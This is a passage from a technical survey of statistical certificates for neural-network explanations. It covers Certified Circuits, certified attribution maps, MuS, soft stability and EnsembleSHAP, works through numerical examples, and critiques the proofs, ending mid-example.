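*Certified Circuits* applies this scheme to ResNet-101, an image classifier in which 3,840 neurons are candidates for each circuit. Anani and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.001$, $n = 1{,}000$ and, for vision, $\tau = 0.95$. They apply the Bonferroni correction, so a neuron's p-value must not exceed

$$\frac{0.001}{3{,}840} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Suppose that a neuron appears in 985 of the 1,000 circuits. Its p-value is the chance of 985 or more votes when the true share is 0.95:

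$$\sum_{k=985}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k}\, 0.95^{k}\, 0.05^{1000-k} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-9}.$$

This is well under the limit, so the neuron goes into the certified circuit. Another neuron appears in 975 circuits. Its observed share of 0.975 is also above the threshold, but its p-value is $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$, almost 200 times the limit, so the procedure abstains.

| Votes out of 1,000 | p-value | If this were the only neuron | As one of 3,840 neurons |
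|---|---|---|---|
| 985 | $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | certified | certified |
| 982 | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | certified | certified |
| 981 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | certified | abstains |
| 975 | $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | certified | abstains |
| 970 | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | abstains | abstains |

The procedure must abstain at 975 votes to keep the chance of any error to at most 0.1%. If all 3,840 neurons had a true share of exactly 0.95, none would deserve a certificate, but on average about 0.2 of them would still reach 975 votes by luck, which is far too many for that limit. The Clopper–Pearson bound leads to the same decisions because, at the corrected error rate, 985 votes give a lower bound of about 0.956 and 975 votes give 0.941.

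Even with the Holm correction, the second neuron would rarely pass, because at least 3,821 of the other neurons would have to pass first, leaving no more than 19 to test.

With more draws, the same share of votes would be enough to certify the neuron. If it received 1,950 votes out of 2,000, the p-value would fall to about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, and the procedure would certify it. However, the user has to decide on 2,000 draws in advance. A user who tries 1,000 and sees the neuron fail cannot validly draw another 1,000 and test again with the same limit, because the first test has already used up the permitted chance of error. Voráček makes this point about smoothing in general and proposes confidence sequences as the remedy. A confidence sequence gives a new interval as the draws accumulate, and the probability that *all* of the intervals contain the true share is at least $1-\alpha$. The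 user can therefore stop whenever the answer is clear.

One of his constructions updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on, and allows an error rate of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ at draw $2^k$. These allowances never add up to more than $\alpha$, however long sampling continues. Each test is therefore stricter (at draw 1,024 the allowance is $\alpha/110$), but a case that is clearly failing can end after a few draws instead of using the full budget.

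### How many draws are enough?

If a component gets every vote, its p-value is $\tau^n$. For a set $\mathcal{U}$ of components with the Bonferroni correction, certification requires $\tau^n \le \alpha/|\mathcal{U}|$. Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(|\mathcal{U}|/\alpha)}{\ln(1/\tau)}.$$

With 3,840 neurons and $\alpha = 0.001$, the numerator is about 15.2. The minimum is 43 draws for $\tau = 0.7$, 144 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 296 for $\tau = 0.95$. For a single neuron, the minimums are 20, 66 and 135. Making thousands of decisions instead of one only roughly doubles the number of draws, because the minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of components.

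Anani and colleagues give the range as 53 to 154 samples for thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9. Both ends are exactly ten higher than the formula gives, probably because they include ten draws for the initial guess, the number Fischer and colleagues used on images. Anani and colleagues conclude that sampling is not a bottleneck and that their 1,000 draws are conservative.

That is true for components that get every vote. For components nearer the threshold, 1,000 draws can be too few. In the example above, a neuron needs 982 votes. It reaches that number about 82% of the time if its true share is 0.985, but only about 9% of the time if its true share is 0.975. The exact smoothed algorithm would include the neuron in both cases. A blank in the certified circuit can therefore mean that the neuron is unstable, or just that the user drew too few subsets to be sure.

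Fischer and colleagues found the same limit in a simulation of 100 components with 100 draws per stage and $\tau = 0.75$. The number of certified components fell as they raised the error rate of the simulated model. The arithmetic suggests that the second stage was the main cause, although they attributed the drop mainly to wrong guesses in the first. When a component is right 90% of the time, 100 first-stage draws have a negligible chance of producing a wrong majority. But with a Bonferroni correction, the component needs 93 of the 100 second-stage votes to pass, and it gets that many only about a fifth of the time. Raising both samples to 1,000 draws removed most of the loss.

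The formula also explains why accuracy collapsed in the street-scene results. With about 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image and 300 draws, a unanimous vote can pass a threshold of at most about 0.93. Accuracy declined gradually up to $\tau = 0.92$ and then collapsed, because above the 0.93 limit the test cannot certify even a pixel that the model labels the same way in every draw.

### Certified attribution maps

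Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, applied this method to explanations a year before *Certified Circuits*. They mark the top $K$% of pixels as important (1) and the rest as unimportant (0), because numerical scores are poorly suited to voting. This turns the attribution map into a segmentation with two labels. They then run the attribution method on noisy copies of the image and apply the procedure of Fischer and colleagues, which either certifies each pixel as important or unimportant, or abstains.

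This method is a precursor of subsampling certificates that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel instead of deleting some of them. It certifies against changes measured by Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance, so it covers small changes in brightness and colour spread across the image, whereas a subsampling certificate covers any change to a limited number of elements. *Certified Circuits* kept the statistical test and replaced the noise with random deletion.

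The default settings were noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, 100 draws, $\tau = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, which give a radius of 0.10. That is a small distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 26 brightness levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or less than a tenth of a level in every value of a 224 by 224 image. The tests covered 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images, with three measures:

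- The certification rate is the share of pixels on which the procedure does not abstain.
- The localisation score uses a two-by-two grid of images from different classes. It is the share of certified important pixels that fall inside the image of the class in question, so random marking would score about 25%.
- The faithfulness test deletes the certified important pixels, starting with the most important, and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence falls.

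Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and RISE gave the best balance across the three measures. LRP passes the classifier's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. RISE covers random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the classifier's output when that pixel is visible. At $K = 10\%$, the smallest value in the localisation comparison, both methods placed almost all their certified important pixels in the correct image. Several gradient-based methods had certification rates close to zero when Anani and colleagues computed attributions directly on the pixels.

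RISE's stability is unsurprising, since it already averages over 6,000 random masks. Certifying it also takes a lot of computation for this reason, because 100 noisy copies with 6,000 masks each require 600,000 runs of the classifier for one image.

When the attributions came from the network's final layer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that keeps only positive gradients) had some of the highest certification rates on the convolutional networks, but they did badly as explanations. Their maps were almost the same grid pattern every time, and they located the object no better than chance. Deleting the pixels they marked still made the classifier's confidence fall sharply. Anani and colleagues suggest that the grid-shaped holes disrupted the classifier without removing the relevant evidence. A map can therefore pass both the stability test and a common test of faithfulness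 without showing where the object is.

Another weakness of the certification rate is that it includes pixels certified as unimportant. At $K = 5$%, 95% of the pixels in any map are unimportant by definition, so a high rate may give little information about the pixels a user wants to see. The rate also depends on the number of draws. At $\tau = 0.95$ it fell to zero for every method, including those with nearly constant maps, because 100 draws were too few. The value of $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, which exceeds $\alpha$ even before any correction for 50,176 pixels.

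### What the confidence level covers

Fischer and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the random draws of subsets in their procedure. Suppose the certification were repeated many times with fresh random subsets, while the dataset, the model, the explanation method and the settings stayed fixed. With $\alpha = 0.001$, at most about one repetition in a thousand would certify at least one component whose true vote share is not above the threshold.

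The 99.9% therefore describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that a particular certificate is right. As Voráček notes, a confidence interval offers no guarantee about an individual estimate after the fact. The 99.9% is also not the probability that a circuit is correct, or that another researcher's photographs would lead to the same one. The calculation treats the photographs as fixed, so it does not account for how someone chose them. It also does not account for a different model or discovery algorithm.

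An error of this kind is often harmless. With a deletion probability of 0.6, protection against one edit needs a true share of only 0.9, while the test uses a threshold of 0.95. If a neuron with a true share of 0.94 passed the test, that would be a statistical error, but the neuron's decision would still survive any single edit. A neuron with a true share below 0.9 has a vanishingly small chance of getting 982 votes.

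The confidence level also applies to one certification at a time. The Bonferroni correction in *Certified Circuits* covers all the neurons in a circuit, but Anani and colleagues certify circuits for 100 ImageNet classes. With a 0.1% chance of error in each circuit, the chance of at least one error among them could be as high as 10%. To have 99.9% confidence in all 100 circuits together, a user would have to divide $\alpha$ by 100 as well. That would raise the minimum number of unanimous draws from 296 to 386, and the votes a neuron needs out of 1,000 from 982 to 986.

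## Will the prediction hold when features are added to an explanation?

Xue and colleagues divided a photograph of a goldfish into 64 square patches and blanked all but the 16 with the highest SHAP scores. A Vision Transformer, an image classifier, still classified the image as a goldfish. When they restored one more patch, it classified the image as an axolotl. The 16 patches were enough for the right classification only while that other patch was blank, so they poorly explain why the model classified the whole photograph as a goldfish.

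Certified attribution maps protect the mask itself, but here the mask is fixed and the guarantee concerns the classifier's answer.

### Four properties of a mask

Let $x$ be an input with $d$ features and $m$ a mask that selects $k$ of them. The entrywise product $x \odot m$ keeps the selected features and sets the rest to zero. Xue and colleagues define four properties, each of which requires the model to predict the same class under certain other masks as it does under $m$. The last column counts those masks when 16 of 64 patches are selected.

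| Property | Masks that must give the same class as $m$ | Number of masks |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The full input | 1 |
| Stability | Every mask that contains all of $m$ | about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Incremental stability with radius $r$ | Every mask that adds at most $r$ features to $m$ | 1,176 for $r = 2$ |
| Decremental stability with radius $r$ | Every mask that contains all of $m$ and omits at most $r$ of the input's features | 1,177 for $r = 2$ |

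Stability implies consistency, because the full input is one of the masks it covers. Incremental stability does not imply consistency, because it covers only a limited number of added features. Suppose a classifier predicts "goldfish" on the full input but "axolotl" on a mask, and still predicts "axolotl" when any one or two features are added to the mask. The mask is incrementally stable with radius 2, but it does not explain the "goldfish" prediction.

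Each unselected feature can be either in or out, so checking full stability means testing $2^{d-k}$ masks. With 48 unselected patches, this would take about 8,900 years at a thousand images per second. Small radii need far fewer runs. Testing each added patch on its own takes 48, and Xue and colleagues did this in some of their experiments. Testing every addition of up to four patches takes 213,052. For radius $r$, the count grows roughly as the $r$-th power of the number of unselected features, so brute force soon becomes impractical for larger radii or finer patches.

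Incremental stability covers adding features to the explanation, while decremental stability covers removing unselected features from the full input. If both radii reach half the number of unselected features (24 patches here), every mask that contains the explanation falls within one of them, and the explanation is fully stable.

### Multiplicative smoothing

To guarantee a radius without checking every mask, a user needs a limit on how much each added feature can change the classifier's output. Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS), the method of Xue and colleagues, creates one by random deletion:

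1. Draw a random mask $s$ that keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$, the keep probability.
2. Blank the features that $s$ drops, and run the base classifier $f$ on what remains to get a probability for each class.
3. Average these probabilities over the random masks. The average is the output of the smoothed classifier, $\tilde f$.

To evaluate an explanation, the user applies the random masks on top of the explanation mask. A patch reaches the base classifier only if both masks keep it. With 16 selected patches and $\lambda = 1/4$, the base classifier receives four patches on average.

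The smoothed classifier is *$\lambda$-Lipschitz* in the mask, which means that changing $r$ entries of the mask changes each class probability by at most $\lambda r$. The proof adapts the argument about photograph 7. If two masks $m$ and $m'$ differ in $r$ features and share the random mask $s$, the base classifier receives different inputs only when $s$ keeps at least one of those features. The chance of that is at most the sum of their keep probabilities, $\lambda r$, and no class probability can change by more than 1 on such a draw. For every class $c$,

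$$\left|\tilde f_c(x \odot m) - \tilde f_c(x \odot m')\right| \le \lambda r.$$

Let $A$ be the top class on the explanation and $B$ the runner-up. Adding $r$ features can lower the probability of $A$ by at most $\lambda r$ and raise that of any other class by at most $\lambda r$, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $2\lambda r$. The answer therefore holds up to the radius

$$r_{\text{inc}} = \frac{\tilde f_A(x \odot m) - \tilde f_B(x \odot m)}{2\lambda}.$$

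Suppose the smoothed classifier gives "goldfish" 80% and "axolotl" 10%, a gap of 0.7. At $\lambda = 1/4$ the formula gives 1.4, so the prediction is guaranteed to hold when one patch is added. At $\lambda = 1/8$ the same gap gives 2.8, which extends the guarantee to two added patches. In practice, the gap would probably change, because halving $\lambda$ leaves the base classifier with only two of the 16 selected patches on average.

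No gap can exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. This ceiling is 2 at $\lambda = 1/4$ and 4 at $\lambda = 1/8$, and reaching it requires complete certainty about the top class. When $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the method cannot certify even one addition. Certifying full stability is impractical because a radius of 24 patches requires $\lambda$ to be at most 1/48, and the base classifier would then receive little more than one patch of the whole photograph at a time.

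The decremental radius has the same formula, with the gap measured on the full input instead of the explanation. The proof shows only that the answer stays the same as on the full input, so the user must also check that the explanation is consistent. The theorem omits this condition, but the experiments count only consistent explanations.

### Why the noise has to multiply

Cohen and colleagues smoothed image classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to the image. Adding the noise to the mask does not work here, because it can reveal patches that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the mask excludes a patch, so its entry is 0, and the noise raises the entry to 0.3. The classifier then receives the patch at 30% of its brightness. If the user instead blanks the patch first and applies the same noise to a mask of ones, the entry becomes 1.3, but the patch stays blank because its pixel values are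 zero.

The two procedures can therefore give different answers, and a limit on how the output changes with the mask may not apply to the masked photograph. Xue and colleagues call the missing property *masking equivalence*, which requires that blanking features before smoothing give the same result as passing the mask to the smoothing procedure. Multiplying by random zeros and ones preserves this property because an excluded feature stays at zero either way.

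### An exact answer from 64 runs

With independent coin flips, 64 patches have $2^{64}$ possible masks, so the user could only estimate the smoothed classifier's output from a sample. But the Lipschitz proof doesn't require independence, only that each feature is kept with the right probability. This is enough because, as in the Bonferroni correction, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances, even if the events are dependent.

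Xue and colleagues use this freedom to reduce the number of masks to $q$, usually 64. They give each patch a fixed position on an imaginary dial with 64 positions. With $\lambda = 1/4$, a window covers 16 neighbouring positions, and the mask keeps the patches inside the window. Turning the window through all 64 positions produces 64 masks, and each patch is in exactly 16 of them. The smoothed classifier is *defined* as the average over these 64 masks, so 64 runs compute it exactly. The certificate therefore has no sampling error and no failure probability, unlike the certificates for segmentation and attribution maps.

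The positions on the dial are arbitrary, and with an unlucky choice, important patches could be kept or dropped together. This might make the smoothed classifier less accurate, but the certificate would still be valid. Xue and colleagues report that they had not encountered this problem.

Dependent masks can certify fewer additions than independent ones. With independent coins at $\lambda = 1/8$, the chance of keeping at least one of three added patches is $1 - (7/8)^3 \approx 0.33$, which is less than the sum of the three chances, 0.375. The gap would shrink by at most 0.66, so a gap of 0.7 would certify three additions instead of two. However, the user would have to estimate the gap from random draws and allow for the error.

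### What MuS certified

The 2023 experiments used two image classifiers (the Vision Transformer and ResNet50) and a language model, RoBERTa, all fine-tuned on masked inputs. The authors' blog, DebugML, gives results for the Vision Transformer on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the top quarter of SHAP scores as explanations. At $\lambda = 1/8$, about 20% of the explanations were consistent and had an incremental radius of at least 1% of the image. One per cent of 64 patches is less than one patch, so the prediction is guaranteed to hold for all of that 20% when one patch is added only if the radii were rounded to whole patches before the percentage was calculated. The largest possible radius at this setting is only four patches, about 6% of the image.

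Decremental radii were larger, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the base classifier being more confident when it starts from the full image. At $\lambda = 1/8$, the classifier receives an average of eight patches from the full image, compared with two from the explanation.

Xue and colleagues also searched 250 photographs for added features that would change the model's answer. The radii from this search often covered up to half of the input, which suggests that the certified radii are very conservative, although the search could have missed harmful additions. Smoothing reduced ResNet50's accuracy much more than that of the two transformers. In a comparison of four attribution methods, SHAP usually needed the fewest features to reach a radius of 1 and plain gradients the most, but the researchers considered the differences too small to be decisive.

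### Soft stability

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which shares two of MuS's three authors, criticises MuS because its guarantee covers the smoothed classifier instead of the original. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to understand a model already in use, because the original model may behave differently on the same masks. It hardly matters to someone who intends to use the smoothed classifier.

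They also object to the loss of accuracy. An anonymous early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives figures for it:

| Keep probability | MuS ceiling (features) | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | none certified | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

RoBERTa was classifying tweets into four emotions, so 39.8% is not far above guessing. The draft describes its classifiers as off-the-shelf, whereas Xue and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for masking, which probably reduces the loss.

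Another objection is that the radii are too small. The proof relies on a single constant, $\lambda$, that must hold for every input and every mask, but most classifiers are less sensitive than $\lambda$ allows around most explanations.

Jin and colleagues respond by changing what the certificate guarantees. They call incremental stability *hard stability*, because every addition must leave the answer unchanged, and they propose *soft stability*, which measures how many additions do. The *stability rate*, $s_r$, is the share of masks with up to $r$ added features that leave the prediction unchanged:

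$$s_r = \Pr_{m' \sim \Delta_r(m)}\left[f(x \odot m') \text{ and } f(x \odot m) \text{ give the same class}\right].$$

Here $\Delta_r(m)$ is the set of masks that contain $m$ and at most $r$ further features, and each mask is equally likely to be selected. A stability rate of exactly 1 is hard stability.

Their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates this rate as a pollster would. It draws $n$ masks from $\Delta_r(m)$, runs the classifier on each, and reports the share that keep the original answer. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, gives the number of draws needed. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

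$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Jin and colleagues write $\delta$ for the failure probability, here called $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives 149.8, so 150 draws are enough. If the classifier gives the original answer on 143 of them, the estimate is 0.953, and the user can claim with 90% confidence that the true rate is at least 0.853. The number of draws doesn't depend on the radius, the number of features or the classifier, and the user can test the original model without smoothing it.

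Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when nearly every draw agrees. If the prediction is unchanged under all 150 masks, Hoeffding's lower bound on the probability that it holds is only 0.90, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound from the same draws is about 0.985.

### How the estimates behave in practice

Jin and colleagues tested SCA on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. They divided each photograph into 196 patches and selected the top 49, leaving 147 that could be added. Soft stability gave informative results at radii of up to 100 patches, where MuS cannot certify anything. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, gradient-based methods had lower rates, and random selections had the lowest. The methods were harder to tell apart on RoBERTa.

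Explanations that look alike can have very different stability rates. On one photograph in the DebugML post, LIME and SHAP select largely the same region, but at radius 2 LIME's rate is 0.37 and SHAP's is 0.76. That difference is much larger than the sampling error.

A stability rate at a large radius mostly reflects large additions. There are far more ways to add 70 patches than to add 5, so a uniform draw from all masks with up to 100 additions nearly always adds between 55 and 92. The prediction could change whenever a single patch was added back, and the explanation would still have a stability rate close to 1 at radius 100. As a remedy, Jin and colleagues mention measuring the rate separately for each exact number of additions and reporting the lowest.

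The rate also depends on how the masks are chosen. Uniform draws scatter the restored patches across the photograph, whereas a person adding context would probably restore neighbouring patches together. The rate counts every change of top class equally. In one example from the draft, added patches change the top class from cardoon to artichoke, a closely related plant, with artichoke ahead by only 50.2% to 49.7%.

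### Can sampling certify hard stability?

Jin and colleagues also present a theorem under the heading of certifying hard stability. It requires every draw to keep the original answer, and

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$, this gives 21.9, so 22 draws are enough. If more than 10% of the masks changed the answer, each draw would have less than a 90% chance of passing, and the chance of all 22 passing would be below $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$. A user who sees 22 passes can therefore claim, at 90% confidence, that at most 10% of the masks change the answer.

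This claim is weaker than hard stability, which allows no such masks at all. Suppose that exactly one of the 147 unselected patches changes the prediction when added. At radius 1 there are 148 masks to draw from, counting the explanation itself, and one of them is bad. The chance that all 22 draws miss it is

$$\left(\frac{147}{148}\right)^{22} \approx 0.86.$$

The test therefore passes about 86% of the time on an explanation that is not hard-stable at radius 1. The theorem is still correct, because the share of bad masks is 0.7%, well below 10%. But it only gives a lower bound on the stability rate, so the name "hard stability" is misleading.

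More draws help only slowly. Jin and colleagues used 150 draws for this test too, and all 150 would miss the bad patch about 36% of the time. Ruling out a single bad mask with 90% confidence takes 340 draws, while testing each of the 147 patches once would give certainty. At larger radii too, drawing with replacement takes about 2.3 times as many runs as there are masks to reach 90% confidence that none is bad, so sampling is always a poor way to establish hard stability. Sampling takes few runs only because it estimates the share of masks that are bad.

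### Worst case and average case

The table compares the two methods with brute force for an explanation that leaves out 147 patches. The run counts are for $q = 64$ in MuS and $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$ in SCA.

| | MuS | SCA | Checking every mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | The smoothed one only | Any, including the original | Any, including the original |
| Guarantee | No addition of up to $r$ features changes the class | The share of additions that keep the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate | No addition of up to $r$ features changes the class |
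| Chance of a wrong certificate | None | At most $\alpha$ | None |
| Largest radius | $1/(2\lambda)$ | No limit | Depends on computing time |
| Runs per explanation | 64 | 150 | 147 for $r=1$; 10,878 for $r=2$; 529,543 for $r=3$ |

Jin and colleagues conclude that SCA gives stronger certificates than MuS from a plot that puts two different quantities on the same axis. They plot the share of photographs whose certified radius is at least $r$ for MuS, and the average share of masks that keep the answer for SCA. A photograph on which 95% of masks keep the answer adds 0.95 to the SCA average and nothing to the MuS count. SCA reaches much larger radii largely because its guarantee allows some masks to change the answer.

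Which guarantee is better depends on who chooses the added features. An average-case guarantee is reasonable for comparing attribution methods, or when the additions are close to random. It gives little protection against an attacker who can search for the one patch that changes the prediction. MuS does protect against such an attacker, provided they only restore original features and don't alter them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical certificates may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

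At very small radii, brute force is often the best choice. With 147 unselected patches, it can certify radius 1 for the *original* classifier in about as many runs as SCA uses, with no loss of accuracy. At $\lambda = 1/4$, MuS cannot certify a radius above 1 in practice, because radius 2 would require a gap of exactly 1. The case for MuS is stronger at radii of 3 or 4, where brute force takes more than half a million runs, but only if the classifier still works on an eighth of the features or fewer.

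### Mild smoothing

SCA does not need smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that a little smoothing can raise the stability rate. They call smoothing mild when $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. Smoothing this mild is too weak for useful MuS certificates. To explain the effect, they write a classifier's score as a sum of contributions from groups of features, where a group contributes only if the mask includes all its members. For example, one contribution to the score for "stop sign" might require both the red octagon and the white lettering.

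Random masking keeps all $t$ members of a group with probability $\lambda^t$, so smoothing multiplies the group's contribution by $\lambda^t$. Contributions from single features shrink by a factor of $\lambda$, those from pairs by $\lambda^2$, and so on. Adding features to an explanation changes the score by completing new groups. Let $Q$ be an upper bound on the average size of this change, and $\gamma$ the change needed to cross the decision boundary. By Markov's inequality, the change exceeds $\gamma$ on at most a share $Q/\gamma$ of the masks, so the stability rate is at least $1 - Q/\gamma$. After smoothing, every contribution is smaller by a factor of $\lambda$ or more, and the lower bound rises to

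$$1 - \frac{\lambda Q}{\gamma}.$$

Smoothing with $\lambda = 0.8$ raises an original lower bound of 0.6 to 0.68, but the rate itself may not rise. If $Q$ exceeds $\gamma$, the original bound is negative and carries no information.

The theorem also keeps the distance to the decision boundary, $\gamma$, fixed, although smoothing usually changes it. Suppose that each class's score is a sum of contributions from single features, with no constant term. Smoothing then multiplies all the scores by $\lambda$, so the top class stays the same on every mask and the stability rate does not change. The bound improves anyway, because the calculation shrinks the changes in score without shrinking $\gamma$.

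The published proof also mistakenly counts only groups made up entirely of added features, leaving out those that combine an added feature with one already in the explanation. For example, if the octagon is in the explanation and the lettering is not, adding the lettering completes their joint group and changes the score, but the proof leaves out this change. Including the mixed groups fixes the mistake. It makes $Q$ larger, but smoothing still shrinks each contribution by at least a factor of $\lambda$.

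The experimental evidence is therefore more persuasive than the theorem. On 200 photographs and 200 tweets, with random selections of a quarter of the features as explanations, mild smoothing generally raised the stability rate. The gains were largest for the two ResNet classifiers and smallest for the Vision Transformer. In the early draft, which used only 50 inputs of each kind, more smoothing did not always bring more stability. The loss of accuracy is also larger than "mild" suggests. At $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy in the draft is 8 points lower for the Vision Transformer and 11 points lower for RoBERTa. The higher stability rate also applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original, so a user who smooths a model to make its explanations more stable gives up SCA's main advantage over MuS.

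## Can an explanation be guaranteed to show what an attacker changed?

An attacker can make an explanation misleading in two ways. In an example from *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), someone alters a photograph of a dog too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier still predicts "dog", but the explanation changes drastically. The pixel certificates of Anani and colleagues protect against this kind of attack by guaranteeing that the explanation stays the same. An explanation-preserving attack instead changes the prediction while keeping the explanation the same, so an analyst who checks the explanation for signs of tampering finds none.

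In *SoK*, their survey of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks by whether the attacker preserves the prediction, preserves the explanation or manipulates both. They find that definitions of robustness may conflict when attackers have different aims, and they call guarantees for explanations the most pressing open question. Wang and Jia present EnsembleSHAP as the first method with a guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks.

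### Scores from votes already counted

EnsembleSHAP explains ensembles like those of randomised ablation, in which a base classifier $f$ votes on random subsets of exactly $k$ of an input's $d$ features. Wang and Jia divide the credit for each subset's vote equally among its $k$ members. For a random subset $z$, the score of feature $i$ for label $c$ is

$$\phi_i(c) = \frac{1}{k}\Pr\left[i \in z \text{ and } f(z) = c\right].$$

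The probability of both events is the chance that the subset contains feature $i$, which is $k/d$, times the chance of label $c$ when it does. The $k$ cancels, which leaves

$$\phi_i(c) = \frac{1}{d}\Pr\left[f(z) = c \mid i \in z\right].$$

Ranking features by score therefore means ranking them by how often the label appears when the feature is present.

Suppose an input has four features, the subsets are pairs, and the base classifier gives a certain label only when feature 1 is present. Three of the six pairs contain feature 1, so the label's vote share is 1/2. Feature 1 gets a score of $\frac12 \times \frac36 = \frac14$. Each of the other features is in one of those three pairs and gets $\frac12 \times \frac16 = \frac1{12}$. The four scores sum to the vote share, 1/2.

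The second formula works better with a limited number of draws. Some features appear in more subsets than others by chance, which raises their scores under the first formula. Dividing by the number of appearances removes this advantage. Wang and Jia tested this with 200 draws per text. They deleted the top 20% of words and counted how often the ensemble's label changed. The correction raised that rate from 82% to 87% on SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, from 95% to 99% on IMDb reviews, and from 92% to 96% on AG News, a set of news items classified by topic.

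LIME and Shapley-value methods would take far more computation than EnsembleSHAP. They query a model on $M$ altered copies of an input, and each query to the ensemble takes $N$ runs of the base classifier. If $M$ and $N$ are both 1,000, one explanation takes a million runs. EnsembleSHAP reuses only the $N$ runs that produced the prediction, and the extra arithmetic takes about 0.03 seconds. This saves computation only for someone who already uses the ensemble.

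### How the scores relate to Shapley values

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the vote share when the feature joins a set of other features. Computing it requires a vote share for every possible set, including those too small to draw $k$ features from. Wang and Jia set the share for these small sets to $1/C$, which is what random guessing among the $C$ labels would give. This choice is artificial, but any other constant would rank the features in the same order.

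EnsembleSHAP satisfies two of the usual Shapley properties. The scores add up to the label's vote share (local accuracy), and two features that contribute equally to every set get the same score (symmetry). It does not satisfy the dummy property, under which a feature that never changes the result scores zero, or linearity, under which the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Wang and Jia instead prove order consistency, meaning that one feature scores at least as high as another exactly when its Shapley value is at least as high. This holds because both measures increase with the number of winning subsets that contain the feature.

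EnsembleSHAP scores can still differ from Shapley values in size and sign. If the four-feature example has two possible labels, the Shapley values are 5/12 for feature 1 and −5/36 for each of the others. The others have negative values because they take up places in the subsets that feature 1 could have filled. EnsembleSHAP ranks the features in the same order but gives them all positive scores. Since no score can be negative, an analyst should compare each one with the average, here 1/8, instead of with zero.

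### The detection theorem

Suppose an attacker replaces up to $T$ features of an input, and the ensemble's label changes from $A$ to $B$. The analyst looks at the $e$ features with the highest scores for $B$ on the altered input. The theorem gives a number $j$ such that at least $j$ of the replaced features should be among these $e$, whichever features the attacker chose. It assumes that the label has changed, that the attacker only replaces features, without inserting or removing any, and that the base classifier stays the same.

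The proof works by contradiction. If fewer than $j$ of the replaced features appear in the top $e$, at least $u = T-j+1$ of them are missing, and at least $v = e-j+1$ unaltered features have taken places there. None of the missing features can then score higher than any of these unaltered ones. Wang and Jia try to show that this is impossible with two bounds:

- To overturn a lead of $\Delta = p_A - p_B$, the attacker must switch at least $\Delta/2$ of all subsets to $B$. Each switched subset contains a replaced feature, so the scores of the replaced features together rise by at least $\Delta/(2k)$.
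- An unaltered feature can gain only from subsets that it shares with a replaced one, so its score rises by at most $\frac1d - \frac1k\binom{d-1-T}{k-1}\big/\binom{d}{k}$.

Let $L$ be the sum of the $u$ lowest scores for $B$ on the original input, $H_v$ the $v$-th highest score, and $\bar H_v$ the average of the $v$ highest. The theorem certifies $j$ detections if, for every label $B$ other than $A$, at least one of these conditions holds:

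$$\frac{1}{u}\left[\frac{\Delta}{2k} - \frac{j-1}{d} + L\right] \ge H_v + \frac1d - \frac1k\,\frac{\binom{d-1-T}{k-1}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

$$\frac{\Delta}{2k}\left(\frac1u - \frac{k-1}{v}\right) \ge \bar H_v + \frac{j-1}{du} - \frac{L}{u}$$

The first condition bounds each unaltered feature separately. The second bounds them together, using the fact that a subset with a replaced feature can include at most $k-1$ unaltered ones. In practice, the user estimates all these quantities from random draws, using lower bounds for $\Delta$ and $L$ and upper bounds for $H_v$ and $\bar H_v$, and searches for the largest $j$ that passes.

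Small subsets make detection easier. At $k = 1$, each vote depends on a single feature, so an attacker can gain votes for $B$ only by raising the scores of the replaced features.

Computing the certificate requires the original input, so an analyst who has only the suspicious version of an email cannot do it. Someone who has the clean email can calculate in advance how many replaced words the explanation would expose if an attack succeeded.

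### Two errors in the proof

The first bound fails when there are more than two labels. Suppose that each of ten words votes alone, with five votes for $A$, four for $B$ and one for $C$. An attacker replaces two of the words that voted for $A$ with words that vote for $C$. $B$ now wins with four votes, against three each for $A$ and $C$, although no vote switched to $B$. With $T = 2$ and $e = 5$, the theorem certifies that the top five words include at least one replaced word. But the four words that voted for $B$ take the first four places, and the other six, including both replaced words, all score zero for $B$. Only one of those six can take the fifth place, so the top five may contain neither replaced word.

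With two labels, the error is subtler. Some subsets may switch *away* from $B$, and if these contain several replaced features each, the scores of the replaced features fall by more than the proof allows. Here is a case with 23 features, of which the attacker replaces seven, and with pairs as subsets:

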